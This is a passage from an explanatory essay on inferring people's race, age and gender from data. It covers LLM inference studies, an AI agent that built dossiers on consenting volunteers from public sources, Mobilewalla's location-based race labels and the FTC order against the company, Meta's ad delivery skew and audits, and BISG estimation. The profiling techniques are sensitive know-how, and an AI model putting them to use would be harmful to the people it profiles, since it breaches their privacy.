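Participants rated 48.8% of Priva-See's inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. Radway and colleagues compare this with the 24.4% accuracy that earlier research found for major data brokers' guesses of age bracket and gender. The comparison is unfair because the brokers had to guess the same attributes for everyone, while Priva-See could choose what to guess about each person. Some of its guesses were also vague enough to fit many people, such as that someone was a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income.

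Only 9.1% of the inferences were about demographics, and the overall figure doesn't show how accurate those were. About a quarter were about location, which the phone had supplied. A few drew on race or culture. For example, the model linked a picture of an Afro comb to African American culture.

According to the participants' corrections, a third of the mistakes were wrong assumptions about income, often because the model inferred that people in a rich area were rich. FindYou, the Columbia tool, used similar reasoning to guess race from census tracts. The participants were also poorer than average, with 29% earning under $25,000 a year compared with 8% of the population, so guesses based on neighbourhoods would have been wrong for more of them.

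Wrong guesses about age, gender or race made up 8.6% of the mistakes. Another 11.9% were inferences that were true of someone other than the participant. For example, the model inferred from a photo that one participant probably owned or rode a horse, but the photo showed the participant's daughter. An app that reads Robin's calendar and photos may likewise infer things about Robin's friends, who never installed it.

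### Which inferences people accept

Participants in the Priva-See study were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some worried about what a false record might lead to, such as a burglar or the tax office believing they were rich. When an accurate inference bothered people, they usually said the subject was private.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, found something similar in a much smaller study. They showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences from their own chat histories, on topics such as goals, interests and relationships as well as identity. The participants rated 215 inferences in total on measures including how accurate, surprising and intrusive each one was. On average they were comfortable with the inferences (4.0 out of 5) and reported more curiosity than distress, though 14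 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

People were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which the team calls the "creepy corner". Average comfort with the 23 inferences of this kind was 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected and 4.82 for those that scored lowest on both intrusiveness and surprise. This suggests that people partly object to not having known what their messages could reveal.

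People seem to have little chance of knowing what a language model can infer from their writing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and then to rewrite the texts to prevent it. Their judgments were only a little better than chance. If that is typical, someone who agrees to share chats or photos usually hasn't given informed consent to the inferences.

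People also cared who would use an inference. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Several participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the company but not with anyone else. That distinction may be hard to maintain, since OpenAI has introduced adverts in ChatGPT that depend on the conversation.

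Some objections concerned text that was not about the user. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the system treated it as facts about that person. Other errors came from people sharing an account. A model that guesses gender from topics could make the same mistake if Robin asked about a friend's pregnancy or a brother's football boots.

Both studies probably understate how much people mind, because everyone in them had agreed to let a program read their private data. About half of the eligible people Radway and colleagues recruited dropped out before the study began, though those who stayed scored about as high on a standard privacy questionnaire as people in earlier research. Eighteen users who are very familiar with AI can't represent the public, and Monteiro and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

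After seeing Priva-See's inferences, participants said they were less comfortable giving apps access to each of the four kinds of data, especially photos, and 52% said they would handle permissions differently. The study had no comparison group, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also did not check which permissions participants later granted.

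### The falling cost of profiling

The cost of hiring a private investigator has protected most people from being investigated. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent, a program that searches and chooses its next step without human direction. It wrote dossiers on consenting volunteers using only sources that anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about family, relationships and location, agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them highly accurate, and their median estimate of how long a person would need for the same work was 30 hours.

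The agent did more than run ordinary web searches. For example, it worked out programmers' time zones from the timestamps on their saved code changes. It occasionally found home addresses, hidden relatives and evidence of affairs.

The agent looked for particular facts about particular people, which is a different task from guessing gender from a chat history, so the results don't show how well it would estimate age, gender or race. But each task can help with the other. A home address identifies a census tract, which in a segregated city is a strong clue to race. An estimated age and gender can help an investigator pick out the right person from several with the same name.

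## Mobilewalla and the sale of demographic profiles built from phone locations

A data broker is a company that collects and sells personal data about people who are not its customers. On 18 June 2020, Mobilewalla, a data broker based near Atlanta, published estimates of the race, gender, age and home city of people who had protested over the police killing of George Floyd. It based the estimates on data about the protesters' phones.

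### The report on the George Floyd protests

BuzzFeed News reported that Mobilewalla's staff chose places where they expected protests, such as the Floyd memorial site in Minneapolis and Gracie Mansion in New York. They then analysed data from 16,902 devices that were in those areas between 29 and 31 May. Some of the devices may have belonged to neighbours, reporters or police officers. The table combines the device counts with the main figures from Mobilewalla's press release, *New Report Reveals Demographics of Black Lives Matter Protesters* (2020).

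| City | Devices | White | African American | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55+ | Lived in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1,866 | 76% | 18% | 69% | 23% | 79% |
| Los Angeles | 4,527 | 78% | 3% | 66% | 20% | 90% |
| Minneapolis | 2,357 | 85% | 11% | 67% | 23% | 87% |
| New York | 8,152 | 76% | 13% | 66% | 24% | 91% |

Mobilewalla's chief executive, Anindya Datta, told BuzzFeed News that the report was not for the police or any public agency. Datta said employees were curious and somewhat alarmed by the looting, and wanted to test whether outside agitators were driving the protests. The last column suggests that outside agitators were not driving them.

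Senator Elizabeth Warren called the report alarming. At the end of July, ten lawmakers from both parties asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate companies that exploit online advertising to sell personal data, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers call for FTC investigation of data brokers*. Their letter objected to Mobilewalla's use of "inferred race data" and to its religious profiles, built from visits to places of worship, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Push FTC to Investigate Online Advertisers* (2020). In August, Warren and three other Democrats wrote to Datta demanding details of what the company collected.

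### From an advert to a racial label

More than four years later, in December 2024, the FTC announced a case against Mobilewalla. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them. The FTC's *Complaint* nevertheless gives an unusually full account of how a broker can label someone it has never dealt with. In Robin's case, the steps would be:

1. Robin opens a free weather app that has space for an advert. Code in the app sends an advertising exchange a "bid request". This contains the time, the name of the app, the make of the phone and the phone's mobile advertising identifier, a code that lets companies track the phone and aim adverts at it. If Robin has location sharing on, it also contains the phone's coordinates.
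2. The exchange shows the request to many potential advertisers and runs an auction that takes a fraction of a second. One bidder wins and places an advert, but the losing bidders have seen the data too.
3. Mobilewalla, one of the losing bidders, keeps the request. It uses the identifier to link this request to others from Robin's phone and to records it has bought from other brokers.
4. Mobilewalla looks at where the phone spends the evening and takes that place to be Robin's home.
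5. It compares the phone's stored locations with a map of shops, churches, clinics and other places, and adds labels to the identifier.

The fifth step for the protest report included checking which places of worship each device had visited. An employee explained in an internal email that "African-American churches indicate you are likely black".

Advertisers generally pay only for the adverts they place, so the data from lost auctions cost very little. The exchanges' terms prohibited bidders from keeping it. Mobilewalla estimated that about 60% of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from these auctions, and that in 2019 it collected more than 273 million identifiers with locations attached. The number of people may be smaller, because one person can have several devices.

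The apps were supposed to obtain consent from their users. Some of Mobilewalla's suppliers gathered data from thousands of apps, but the FTC alleges that the company typically checked the notices of only three to five of them, and only once. An employee replied "This deal is dead" when a potential client asked for specific consents from US consumers.

The labels and locations had many uses besides reports. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla helped clients target pregnant women, Hispanic churchgoers and LGBTQ+ people. It drew a virtual boundary, or geofence, around nurses' homes and workplaces so that a client could recruit them for a competitor. It also tried to track union organisers. For government purposes, it transferred thousands of coordinates for particular phones and named the apps that had supplied them, including gay dating apps. It also advertised that it could tell whether someone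 had attended a political rally in the past five years. In 2020 Datta had told BuzzFeed News that the company did not plan to give clients information about who had attended a protest.

### What the order forbids and what it leaves lawful

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 13 January 2025, lasts for at least 20 years. Its main prohibitions and duties are:

- Mobilewalla may not acquire or keep personal data from advertising auctions for any purpose except taking part in them. The FTC had never before alleged that this practice was unfair.
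- It may not sell or use location data tied to sensitive places, including clinics, religious organisations, union offices, LGBTQ+ venues, protests, and places that mainly provide services based on race or ethnicity.
- It may not sell or disclose location data that could reveal where someone lives.
- It must check that its suppliers have people's consent, and stop using location data that lacks it.
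- It must delete old location data for which it can't show consent, and the labels and models built from that data, unless it obtains consent or de-identifies the data in time.

These rules would stop Mobilewalla from using church visits to guess race, but the order doesn't ban guessing race altogether. Robin's college library, taqueria and gym are not on the list of sensitive places. If Robin tapped "agree" on a clear enough notice, Mobilewalla could still use visits to all three to estimate Robin's age, gender or race.

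The order also exempts coarse location data, which reveal only a ZIP code or a census block location with a radius of at least 1,850 feet. A circle of that radius covers about one square kilometre. In a suburb with 2,000 residents per square kilometre, it would hold about half as many people as an average census tract, so the location could still be a useful clue to race.

The order also exempts data that Mobilewalla has properly de-identified, so the company may still be able to publish another set of pie charts about a protest. The order's definition of location data excludes data collected outside the United States for federal national security purposes. The order binds only Mobilewalla and those acting with it, so other brokers can ignore its terms unless the FTC takes action against them.

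### Whether drawing the conclusion is itself unfair

Of the five counts, the one that matters most for demographic inference alleged that sorting people by sensitive characteristics was itself an unfair practice, and the commissioners disagreed about it. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, rejected this count but supported those on selling precise locations, keeping auction data and failing to verify consent.

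Ferguson compares a broker to a private investigator, who may lawfully follow someone to a church, conclude that the person practises that religion, and sell the conclusion to a client. But the law forbids hiding a camera inside the church. On this view, a company that obtained its data lawfully may draw any conclusion from it, although using a conclusion about race to refuse someone a job or a home could break civil rights law. Ferguson also argues that any list of sensitive traits is arbitrary. The FTC's list included attending a protest, which is a public act, but left out owning a gun, which many people would want to keep private.

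The point about lists is good, but the comparison with an investigator is weaker. An investigator has to choose a target and then follow that person, which is expensive. Mobilewalla could pick a place and a past date, then look up everyone whose phone was there. Few people who let a weather app use their location would expect that.

Ferguson would require consent for selling conclusions drawn from data, just as for selling the data itself, and thinks vague or hidden notices may not be enough. In practice, the two sides disagree only about people who have agreed to a clear notice. Ferguson would allow a broker to sell a label such as "likely Black" for these people, whereas under the FTC's count the sale could still be unfair. A week after the final order, Ferguson became the FTC's chairman.

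### Enforcement since the order

Mobilewalla was one of several data brokers the FTC acted against. The agency had already barred X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling sensitive location data, and it finalised an order against Gravy Analytics at about the same time as the one against Mobilewalla. Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers Over Sensitive Location Data* notes that a data breach at Gravy was reported days before its order became final. Such a breach can expose location histories to people who want them for purposes other than advertising.

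The FTC has continued these cases under its new leadership. In May 2026 it settled its 2022 lawsuit accusing Kochava of selling location data from hundreds of millions of devices. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) reports that the settlement bars Kochava from selling sensitive location data, with a narrow exception. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the exception requires both the person's consent and a service that the person asked for. This is stricter than requiring consent alone, because hardly anyone asks for a service that involves selling information about their race to advertisers.

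In June 2026 the Supreme Court sided 8–1 with the telecoms regulator in its attempt to fine the phone companies AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, according to Techdirt's coverage of location data.

States have also become more active. In August 2026, California's privacy regulator issued its second decision requiring an out-of-state broker to pay a penalty (Gillies, 2026, *State Privacy Regulator Issues Second Decision Penalizing Out-of-State Data Broker*). The regulator then warned brokers that they face a fine of $200 for each day their public registration is wrong, including about whether they collect precise locations (CalPrivacy, 2026, *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information*). In Maryland, which has one of the country's strictest privacy laws, advocates have asked the state to investigate brokers for selling data to police and immigration agencies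 (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*).

U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement stopped buying Americans' phone locations in 2023, but contracting documents indicate that it has started again, according to a March letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

Most of this enforcement concerns the collection and sale of location data, and it protects people from inference mainly by keeping companies from getting that data. Speakers on a panel reported by StateScoop pointed out that state laws often don't cover what a company infers from data it already holds. California's rules on inferred data go further than most.

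### How accurate the labels are

BuzzFeed News found it unclear how accurate Mobilewalla's protest figures were, and there are good reasons to doubt them. Mobilewalla estimated that 76% to 85% of protesters in the four cities were white. About 60% of Americans are non-Hispanic white, and a survey by Pew Research Center (2020) found that the 6% of US adults who had recently attended a protest about race were more likely to be nonwhite than Americans overall. For Mobilewalla's figures to be right, protesters in the four cities would have to be much whiter than protesters elsewhere. The comparison is rough, because Pew asked about a month of protests across the country. Mobilewalla also put the Hispanic share of protesters in Los Angeles below 10%, although nearly half of the city's residents are Hispanic.

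The way Mobilewalla sorted people may explain part of the gap. The press release calls the largest group "white", but according to BuzzFeed News, the report itself called it "Caucasian/Others". Suppose 300 of 1,000 protesters are Black and a broker's records link 120 of them to a Black church. If the broker puts everyone else in the "others" group, it will report that 12% of the crowd is Black instead of 30%, even though all 120 of its "Black" labels are correct. Mobilewalla also used other clues, so its error may have been smaller, but any group that the company found hard to recognise would tend to be undercounted in the same way.

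The age estimates are also odd. In Atlanta, the published shares leave only about 8% for people aged 35 to 54, compared with 23% for those aged 55 and over. A model that often puts middle-aged people in the wrong bracket seems a likelier explanation than a crowd with almost three times as many people in the older group.

A 2019 study by Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield tested audience segments that brokers sold to advertisers and found that they varied greatly in quality and were often inaccurate. The Priva-See study cites an accuracy of 24.4% for brokers' guesses of age bracket and gender, but that figure has to be compared with the group's share of the population. Men aged 25 to 54 make up about a quarter of American adults, so a broker's list of them that was right 24.4% of the time would be no better than a random list. For a group that made up 5% of adults, the same accuracy would be nearly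 five times that of a random list.

These results concern the wider trade in consumer profiles, so labels built from phone locations could be more or less accurate. In a March 2020 email, Mobilewalla's chief executive claimed that the company identified home addresses more accurately than its competitors because it stored data for longer. That may well be true, but a correct address can still lead to a wrong guess about race.

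### Harm from wrong labels, and the defence of aggregate data

A buyer can act on a label without knowing that it is wrong. Holder (2020), in *The Legal Status of Inferences*, notes that organisations base decisions on inferences they can never be completely certain of. Mobilewalla built its segment of pregnant women by finding devices that had visited pregnancy centres and maternity clinics, so the segment could have included midwives, receptionists and visiting sisters. Adverts for baby clothes could mislead these women's families, much like the retailer's vouchers that worried Kosinski and colleagues. The women would have no obvious way to find out which company to correct.

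Saira Hussain, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told BuzzFeed News that people may stay away from protests if they fear that the government could get the data. This would harm them even if Mobilewalla guessed their race, age and gender wrongly.

The industry usually defends itself by saying that its reports are aggregate and its data pseudonymous. The protest report was aggregate: it consisted of 60 pie charts and named nobody. Such statistics can also be valuable, as the finding about outside agitators was. But to make the charts, Mobilewalla first had to estimate the traits of individual devices' owners, and the FTC alleges that it also sold raw location data and labels tied to individual identifiers.

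An advertising identifier contains no name, but it can still be linked to a person. Mobilewalla had bought phone numbers linked to identifiers, and other brokers sell services that match identifiers to names and addresses. Location alone can also narrow the search, since a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office could belong to very few people. The FTC's order therefore does not count location data as de-identified if it is linked to an advertising identifier or a home address. The FTC's complaint cites a Catholic priest who had to resign after a group identified him by name from phone location data that showed visits to LGBTQ+ venues.

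## Race estimates in Facebook advertising and in audits for discrimination

Unlike Mobilewalla, which sold its labels to outside buyers, Facebook kept its labels in-house but let advertisers use them to choose who would see an ad. In October 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* that it had bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories, aimed it at people looking for a home, and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. ProPublica said Facebook approved the ad, which was not for a real home, 15 minutes after the order. The US Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing ads that indicate a preference based on race.

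### Ethnic affinity and the 2019 settlements

Facebook assigned "ethnic affinities" to users based on the pages and posts they had liked or engaged with, and did not ask them their race. Steve Satterfield, a policy manager at the company, told ProPublica that an affinity was not the same as race. He said an advertiser might have an innocent reason to exclude a group, such as leaving the Hispanic group out of a campaign in English to compare its performance with that of a campaign in Spanish.

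The distinction is real, but it makes little difference to the people excluded. A label built from Likes can match race closely, as Kosinski and colleagues had already found, but it can also be wrong. If Robin's local radio station broadcasts in Spanish, a few Likes for it might put Robin in the Hispanic group, whatever Robin's ethnicity. A landlord who excluded that group would then hide a flat from Robin, who would have little chance of noticing that the ad was missing.

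In March 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups that had sued over its advertising tools. It agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postal code. It also changed a tool called Lookalike Audience. *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* explains that an advertiser gives this tool a list of existing customers and Facebook finds the users most similar to them. A landlord with mostly white tenants could therefore get a mostly white audience without selecting a race.

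For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced the tool with Special Ad Audience, which ignored traits such as age and gender when finding similar people. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, cite an audit that found demographic bias even after the settlement. A user's behaviour can still indicate the traits that the tool ignored.

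### Skewed delivery when the advertiser selects no group

An advertiser's settings determine who may see an ad. Facebook then decides which of those people do see it, a step called delivery. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed in *Discrimination through optimization* that delivery can be skewed even when the settings are highly inclusive. Both the advertiser's budget and the ad's content contributed to the skew.

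The content matters because Facebook predicts how each user will react to it. Whenever there is space for an ad, the company runs an auction and ranks the competing ads by

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

where the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will click, or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose a landlord bids $2 per click and, for simplicity, every ad has a quality score of zero. The system predicts that 2.1% of users in group A and 1.9% of users in group B will click. The landlord's ad is then worth 4.2 cents for a user in A and 3.8 cents for a user in B. If the rival ad is always worth 4 cents, everyone in A sees the landlord's ad and nobody in B does.

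Real auctions are less extreme, because rival bids vary and predictions differ from person to person. But a small difference in predicted interest can cause a large difference in who sees an ad. The system can produce this difference without race labels, by learning from past clicks that people with certain habits tend to ignore certain ads.

An advertiser's budget affects who sees its ads because advertisers compete in auctions. If others pay more to reach women, for example, an advertiser with a small budget will win more auctions for men.

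To separate Facebook's predictions from these market effects, auditors run two ads, such as one for hip-hop and one for music in general, at the same time and with the same target audience. Competition and users' online habits affect both ads alike, so a difference in who sees them suggests that the delivery system caused it.

The auditors also need to know the recipients' race, which Facebook doesn't report. One solution uses North Carolina's public voter file, which lists voters' race. The auditors upload a list containing only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from others. Facebook reports how many people in each part of the state saw the ad, which unintentionally reveals how many Black and white people saw it. Unlike the guesses from Instagram check-ins, this method doesn't depend on segregation, because the auditors choose which race can receive the ad in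 each area.

### The 2022 settlement and Meta's correction system

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging that the algorithms that choose who sees housing ads relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. Meta settled within days. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the company paid $115,054, the maximum penalty available, and stopped using Special Ad Audience for housing ads. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to correct skewed delivery.

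The system compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. A group's eligible share is its share of the potential audience's views of all ads, for any product, in the previous 30 days. Its delivered share is its share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' eligible and delivered shares. The figures below are invented.

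| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 14% | 8% | 6 |
| Hispanic | 18% | 15% | 3 |
| White | 58% | 68% | 10 |
| Other | 10% | 9% | 1 |

The differences add up to 20, so the variance is 10%. Meta would have to move 10 of every 100 views from white users to the other groups to match the eligible shares. The settlement requires 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views to have a racial variance of no more than 10%, and 61% of these housing ads to have a variance of no more than 5%.

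Meta reduces the variance by changing bids. In the earlier auction, a 10% higher bid would make the landlord's ad worth about 4.2 cents for users in group B, enough to beat the rival. The software that changes the bids receives the latest measure of variance and a numerical summary of the user, but no individual's estimated race. It picks the change that it predicts will reduce the variance. The summary draws on behaviour that correlates with race, so the system can still treat people differently along racial lines without labelling anyone by race.

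Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running two copies of the same ad. They declared one as a housing ad, which switches the correction on, and left the other undeclared. None of the ads was for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads. In all 18 pairs used to measure race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it.

The team had no access to the true eligible shares, so it estimated them by averaging the results of the corrected ads. That method itself tends to make those ads look close to the target. But a separate estimate, based on how many people in each group Meta could match to an account, was nearly the same (43% Black instead of 42%), so the finding seems sound for these ads in this one state.

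On average, the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people for the same money, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of the six pairs of hair-product ads that the team examined more closely, the correction reduced the number of people who saw the ad in both of the groups compared. The settlement allows this because it sets targets for the mix of views, not for how many people see an ad.

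Meta also applies the system voluntarily to job and credit ads, apparently with much less effect. Without correction, 60% to 65% of the people who saw the hair-product ad were Black. That share fell to about 43% when the team declared the ad as a housing ad, but only to between 55% and 60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad.

Another weakness is that every ad counts equally towards the targets. Meta could meet the 10% target while leaving the largest 19% of ads uncorrected. In a sample of 2024 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. The paper describes this as a gap in the terms, without claiming that Meta has used it.

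### Oversight and litigation up to 2026

The consulting firm Guidehouse checks Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, but it doesn't run test ads, so it can do little to check those totals.

When the parties agreed on the targets in January 2023, the Justice Department said court oversight would last through 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, outsiders must now rely on Meta's own statements that it still corrects housing ads, or pay to run their own test ads.

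A newer case concerns college ads, a category the system does not correct. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that it steers for-profit colleges' ads disproportionately to Black users and public colleges' ads disproportionately to white users. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, whose author used to work for one of the groups behind the suit, links the claim to a study by Princeton researchers.

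Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing, among other things, that the complaint didn't show how many Black users in the city, if any, had received such ads. The judge refused in July 2025, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). As courts do at that stage, the judge took the allegations as true and decided only that they were enough for the case to proceed. No reported ruling since then has settled whether they are true.

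The local law behind the suit covers discrimination based on "actual or perceived" race, so a company that guessed someone's race wrongly couldn't easily use the mistake as a defense.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The settlement measures variance by race, but Meta doesn't know most users' race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with a location, in Meta's case a ZIP code. For each race, BISG multiplies the probability of that race given the surname by the share of that race's members who live in the area:

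P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

It then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Suppose 60% of people with Robin's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. Robin's area is home to 1 in every 10,000 members of A and 4 in every 10,000 members of B. The products are in the ratio 0.60 × 1 to 0.40 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6, so the probability that Robin belongs to B is 1.6/2.2, or 73%.

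The share of a group that lives in an area is easily confused with the area's racial make-up. If A has 200 million members nationwide and B has 40 million, Robin's area contains 20,000 people from A and 16,000 from B. Most people with Robin's surname belong to A, and so do most people in the area, but Robin probably belongs to B. B makes up only 17% of the two groups nationally but 40% of people with the surname and 44% of the area's residents, so the surname and the area are each evidence for B. Multiplying the surname probabilities by the area's make-up, instead of by the share of each group that lives there, would count A's national majority twice and give a 65% probability for A.

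BISG assumes that, within each race, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails wherever families with the same name settle near each other. The method also works badly for surnames that several groups share.

Facebook's researchers were estimating ethnicity from names years before ProPublica's test. Chang, Rosenn and colleagues (2010), in *ePluribus*, started from a census table of surnames. About 98% of Americans named Yoder are white, for example, and 90% of those named Washington are Black. Their model needed no users whose ethnicity was already known. It estimated the ethnic make-up of the whole site and the ethnicity of each user together, using each estimate to adjust the other. If a site has an unusually large number of Asian users, someone on it named Lee is more likely to be Asian than the census table suggests.

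The model also learned from first names. If many users with typically Black surnames are called Latoya, the name becomes a clue that a user called Latoya Smith is Black. The team tested the method on 77,954 users of Myspace, another social network, who had stated their ethnicity. The method estimated the group's ethnic make-up much better than the census table alone, which overestimated the white share. First names helped mainly in telling Black users from white ones. The team then ran the model on Facebook's US users, who had not been asked for their ethnicity, to study how diverse the site was and who befriended whom.

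### The case for and against estimating race

A landlord can use a race estimate to exclude people, and an auditor can use the same estimate to detect the exclusion. Both would be difficult without any data on race. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes how many US states and localities left race out of their records early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

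Companies' lawyers usually advise against collecting data on race unless the law requires it, and a company that finds a disparity and has no plan to fix it may face legal claims. In some fields, the law forbids companies from asking people their race but allows them to use race to check for discrimination. These constraints push companies towards estimating race, even though estimates carry some of the greatest risks to accuracy and privacy.

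The case against estimating race is that it creates the sensitive record that people like Robin avoided creating. Robin has no say in the label and may never learn that it exists. A new owner or manager of the company could use it for pricing or targeting. Andrus and Villeneuve also object that a single "race" column leaves out most of what belonging to a racial group involves, and gives whoever designs the column the power to define unfair treatment.

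Imana and colleagues point out that BISG is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can calculate the same probabilities. The estimate therefore reveals very little. But a ready-made column of labels for millions of users makes it trivial to exclude a whole group, even if someone could easily work out a single label by hand, so limiting who may use the column and for what is more important than keeping it secret.

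Privacy protections can also make the audit harder. Meta uses differential privacy, adding random noise to its counts before its software adjusts the bids and again before it reports to Guidehouse. It hasn't disclosed how much noise it adds, so if an outside test disagrees with its figures, Meta can attribute the difference to the noise and nobody else can check.

### How wrong labels distort an audit

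Upturn, a US research and advocacy group, tested whether estimates of race are good enough to measure discrimination. In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022) used data from Uber users who had stated their race and consented to the research. They compared the disparities measured using estimated race with those measured using people's own answers. The estimates got the size of the disparities significantly wrong, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but could still be useful for showing which group was worse off. They could therefore justify a closer investigation, but would be a poor basis for calculating compensation.

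The errors have a more predictable effect in advertising audits. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters and labelled each person with a race if its probability was above 50%, the cutoff Meta uses. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black.

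An example with rounded versions of these rates shows how they affect an audit. Suppose an auditor uploads two lists of 10,000 people each. The list labelled Black contains 5,000 Black people and 5,000 white people, and the list labelled white contains 1,500 Black people and 8,500 white people. A neutral ad reaches 5% of everyone, while a job ad reaches 4% of Black users and 6% of white users.

| Labels used | Job ad: "Black" recipients | Job ad: "white" recipients | "Black" share, job ad | "Black" share, neutral ad |
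|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 400 | 600 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Estimated race | 500 | 570 | 46.7% | 50.0% |

With correct labels, the auditor would find a gap of 10 percentage points, far too large to be due to chance with about 1,000 recipients per ad. With estimated labels, the gap shrinks to 3.3 points, which is not statistically significant. The auditor would probably conclude that the delivery system was fair.

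Under the paper's assumptions, wrong race labels always make a real skew look smaller and never create a false one. An audit of this kind is therefore more trustworthy when it finds skew than when it finds none. Imana and colleagues also show how to correct the figures using the known error rates. The correction recovered the hidden skew in simulations, but they have not yet tried it on real ads.

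Raising the cutoff to 70% reduces the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%. But the auditor then has to leave out everyone whose name and address indicate race less clearly, which makes an audience of the same size more expensive to assemble.

The main assumption, that the delivery system responds to people's true race, may not be quite right. If the system responds partly to neighbourhood, white residents of a mostly Black area may miss the job ad too. BISG would tend to label these people Black, so its mistakes would hide less of the skew than the assumption implies.

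Meta's variance figures depend on labels with the same 50% cutoff, so the actual variance might be larger than Meta reports. Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the correction system using the race listed in voters' records instead, and the variance still fell, which is reassuring on this point.

### Self-report, encrypted matching and group-level estimates

Asking people directly gives them the most control, and Meta and LinkedIn have both invited users to state their race or other traits. But Robin, who leaves every optional field blank, would be missing from the data. Perceived race is the better measure where discrimination depends on how people look, so Airbnb has people judge guests' race from names and photos.

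Encryption can let a company use survey answers without seeing them. In one design, a survey firm asks a sample of users whether they belong to group B and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. The firm splits each answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 731 and −730 for a yes, and sends one to each of two independent organisations. The platform tells both organisations which respondents saw an ad. Each organisation adds up its numbers for those respondents and publishes only the total. The sum of the two totals is the number of respondents in group B who saw the ad.

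Only the survey firm sees an individual's answer, unless the two organisations collude. They also have to withhold totals for very small groups, since a total for one person is that person's answer. Apple has taken a related approach, analysing demographic data on users' own devices instead of collecting it centrally. These designs protect people better than a stored column of estimates does, but they still depend on people being willing to answer.

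An auditor can make group-level estimates without asking anyone their race. As in the Texas study of people's movements, the auditor can keep Robin's 73% as a probability instead of turning it into a label, add up the probabilities for everyone who saw an ad, and then delete the individual figures. This works well for estimating a crowd's make-up, as Chang and colleagues did, but less well for measuring unequal treatment. If everyone in the audience had the same 73% probability, the estimated rates at which A and B saw the ad would be identical, even if only members of A had seen it.

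## Age estimates from behaviour on ChatGPT, YouTube and other services

An auditor can measure discrimination with totals for a whole group, but a service with special rules for children has to decide which accounts those rules apply to. In 2025 and 2026, several of the largest services began to base that decision partly on users' behaviour. The usual alternative is to ask for a date of birth at sign-up, which a 13-year-old can easily falsify.

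### The lawsuits and laws behind the estimates

OpenAI introduced its age-prediction system for ChatGPT under legal pressure. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, counts seven lawsuits in 2025 alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm. By October 2026 there were at least a dozen suits over delusions, self-harm or suicide, according to Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

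OpenAI also had a commercial reason to estimate users' ages, because it wanted to offer erotic chats to adults and needed a way to keep children out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the company's advisory board unanimously opposed the plan. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely in early March 2026.

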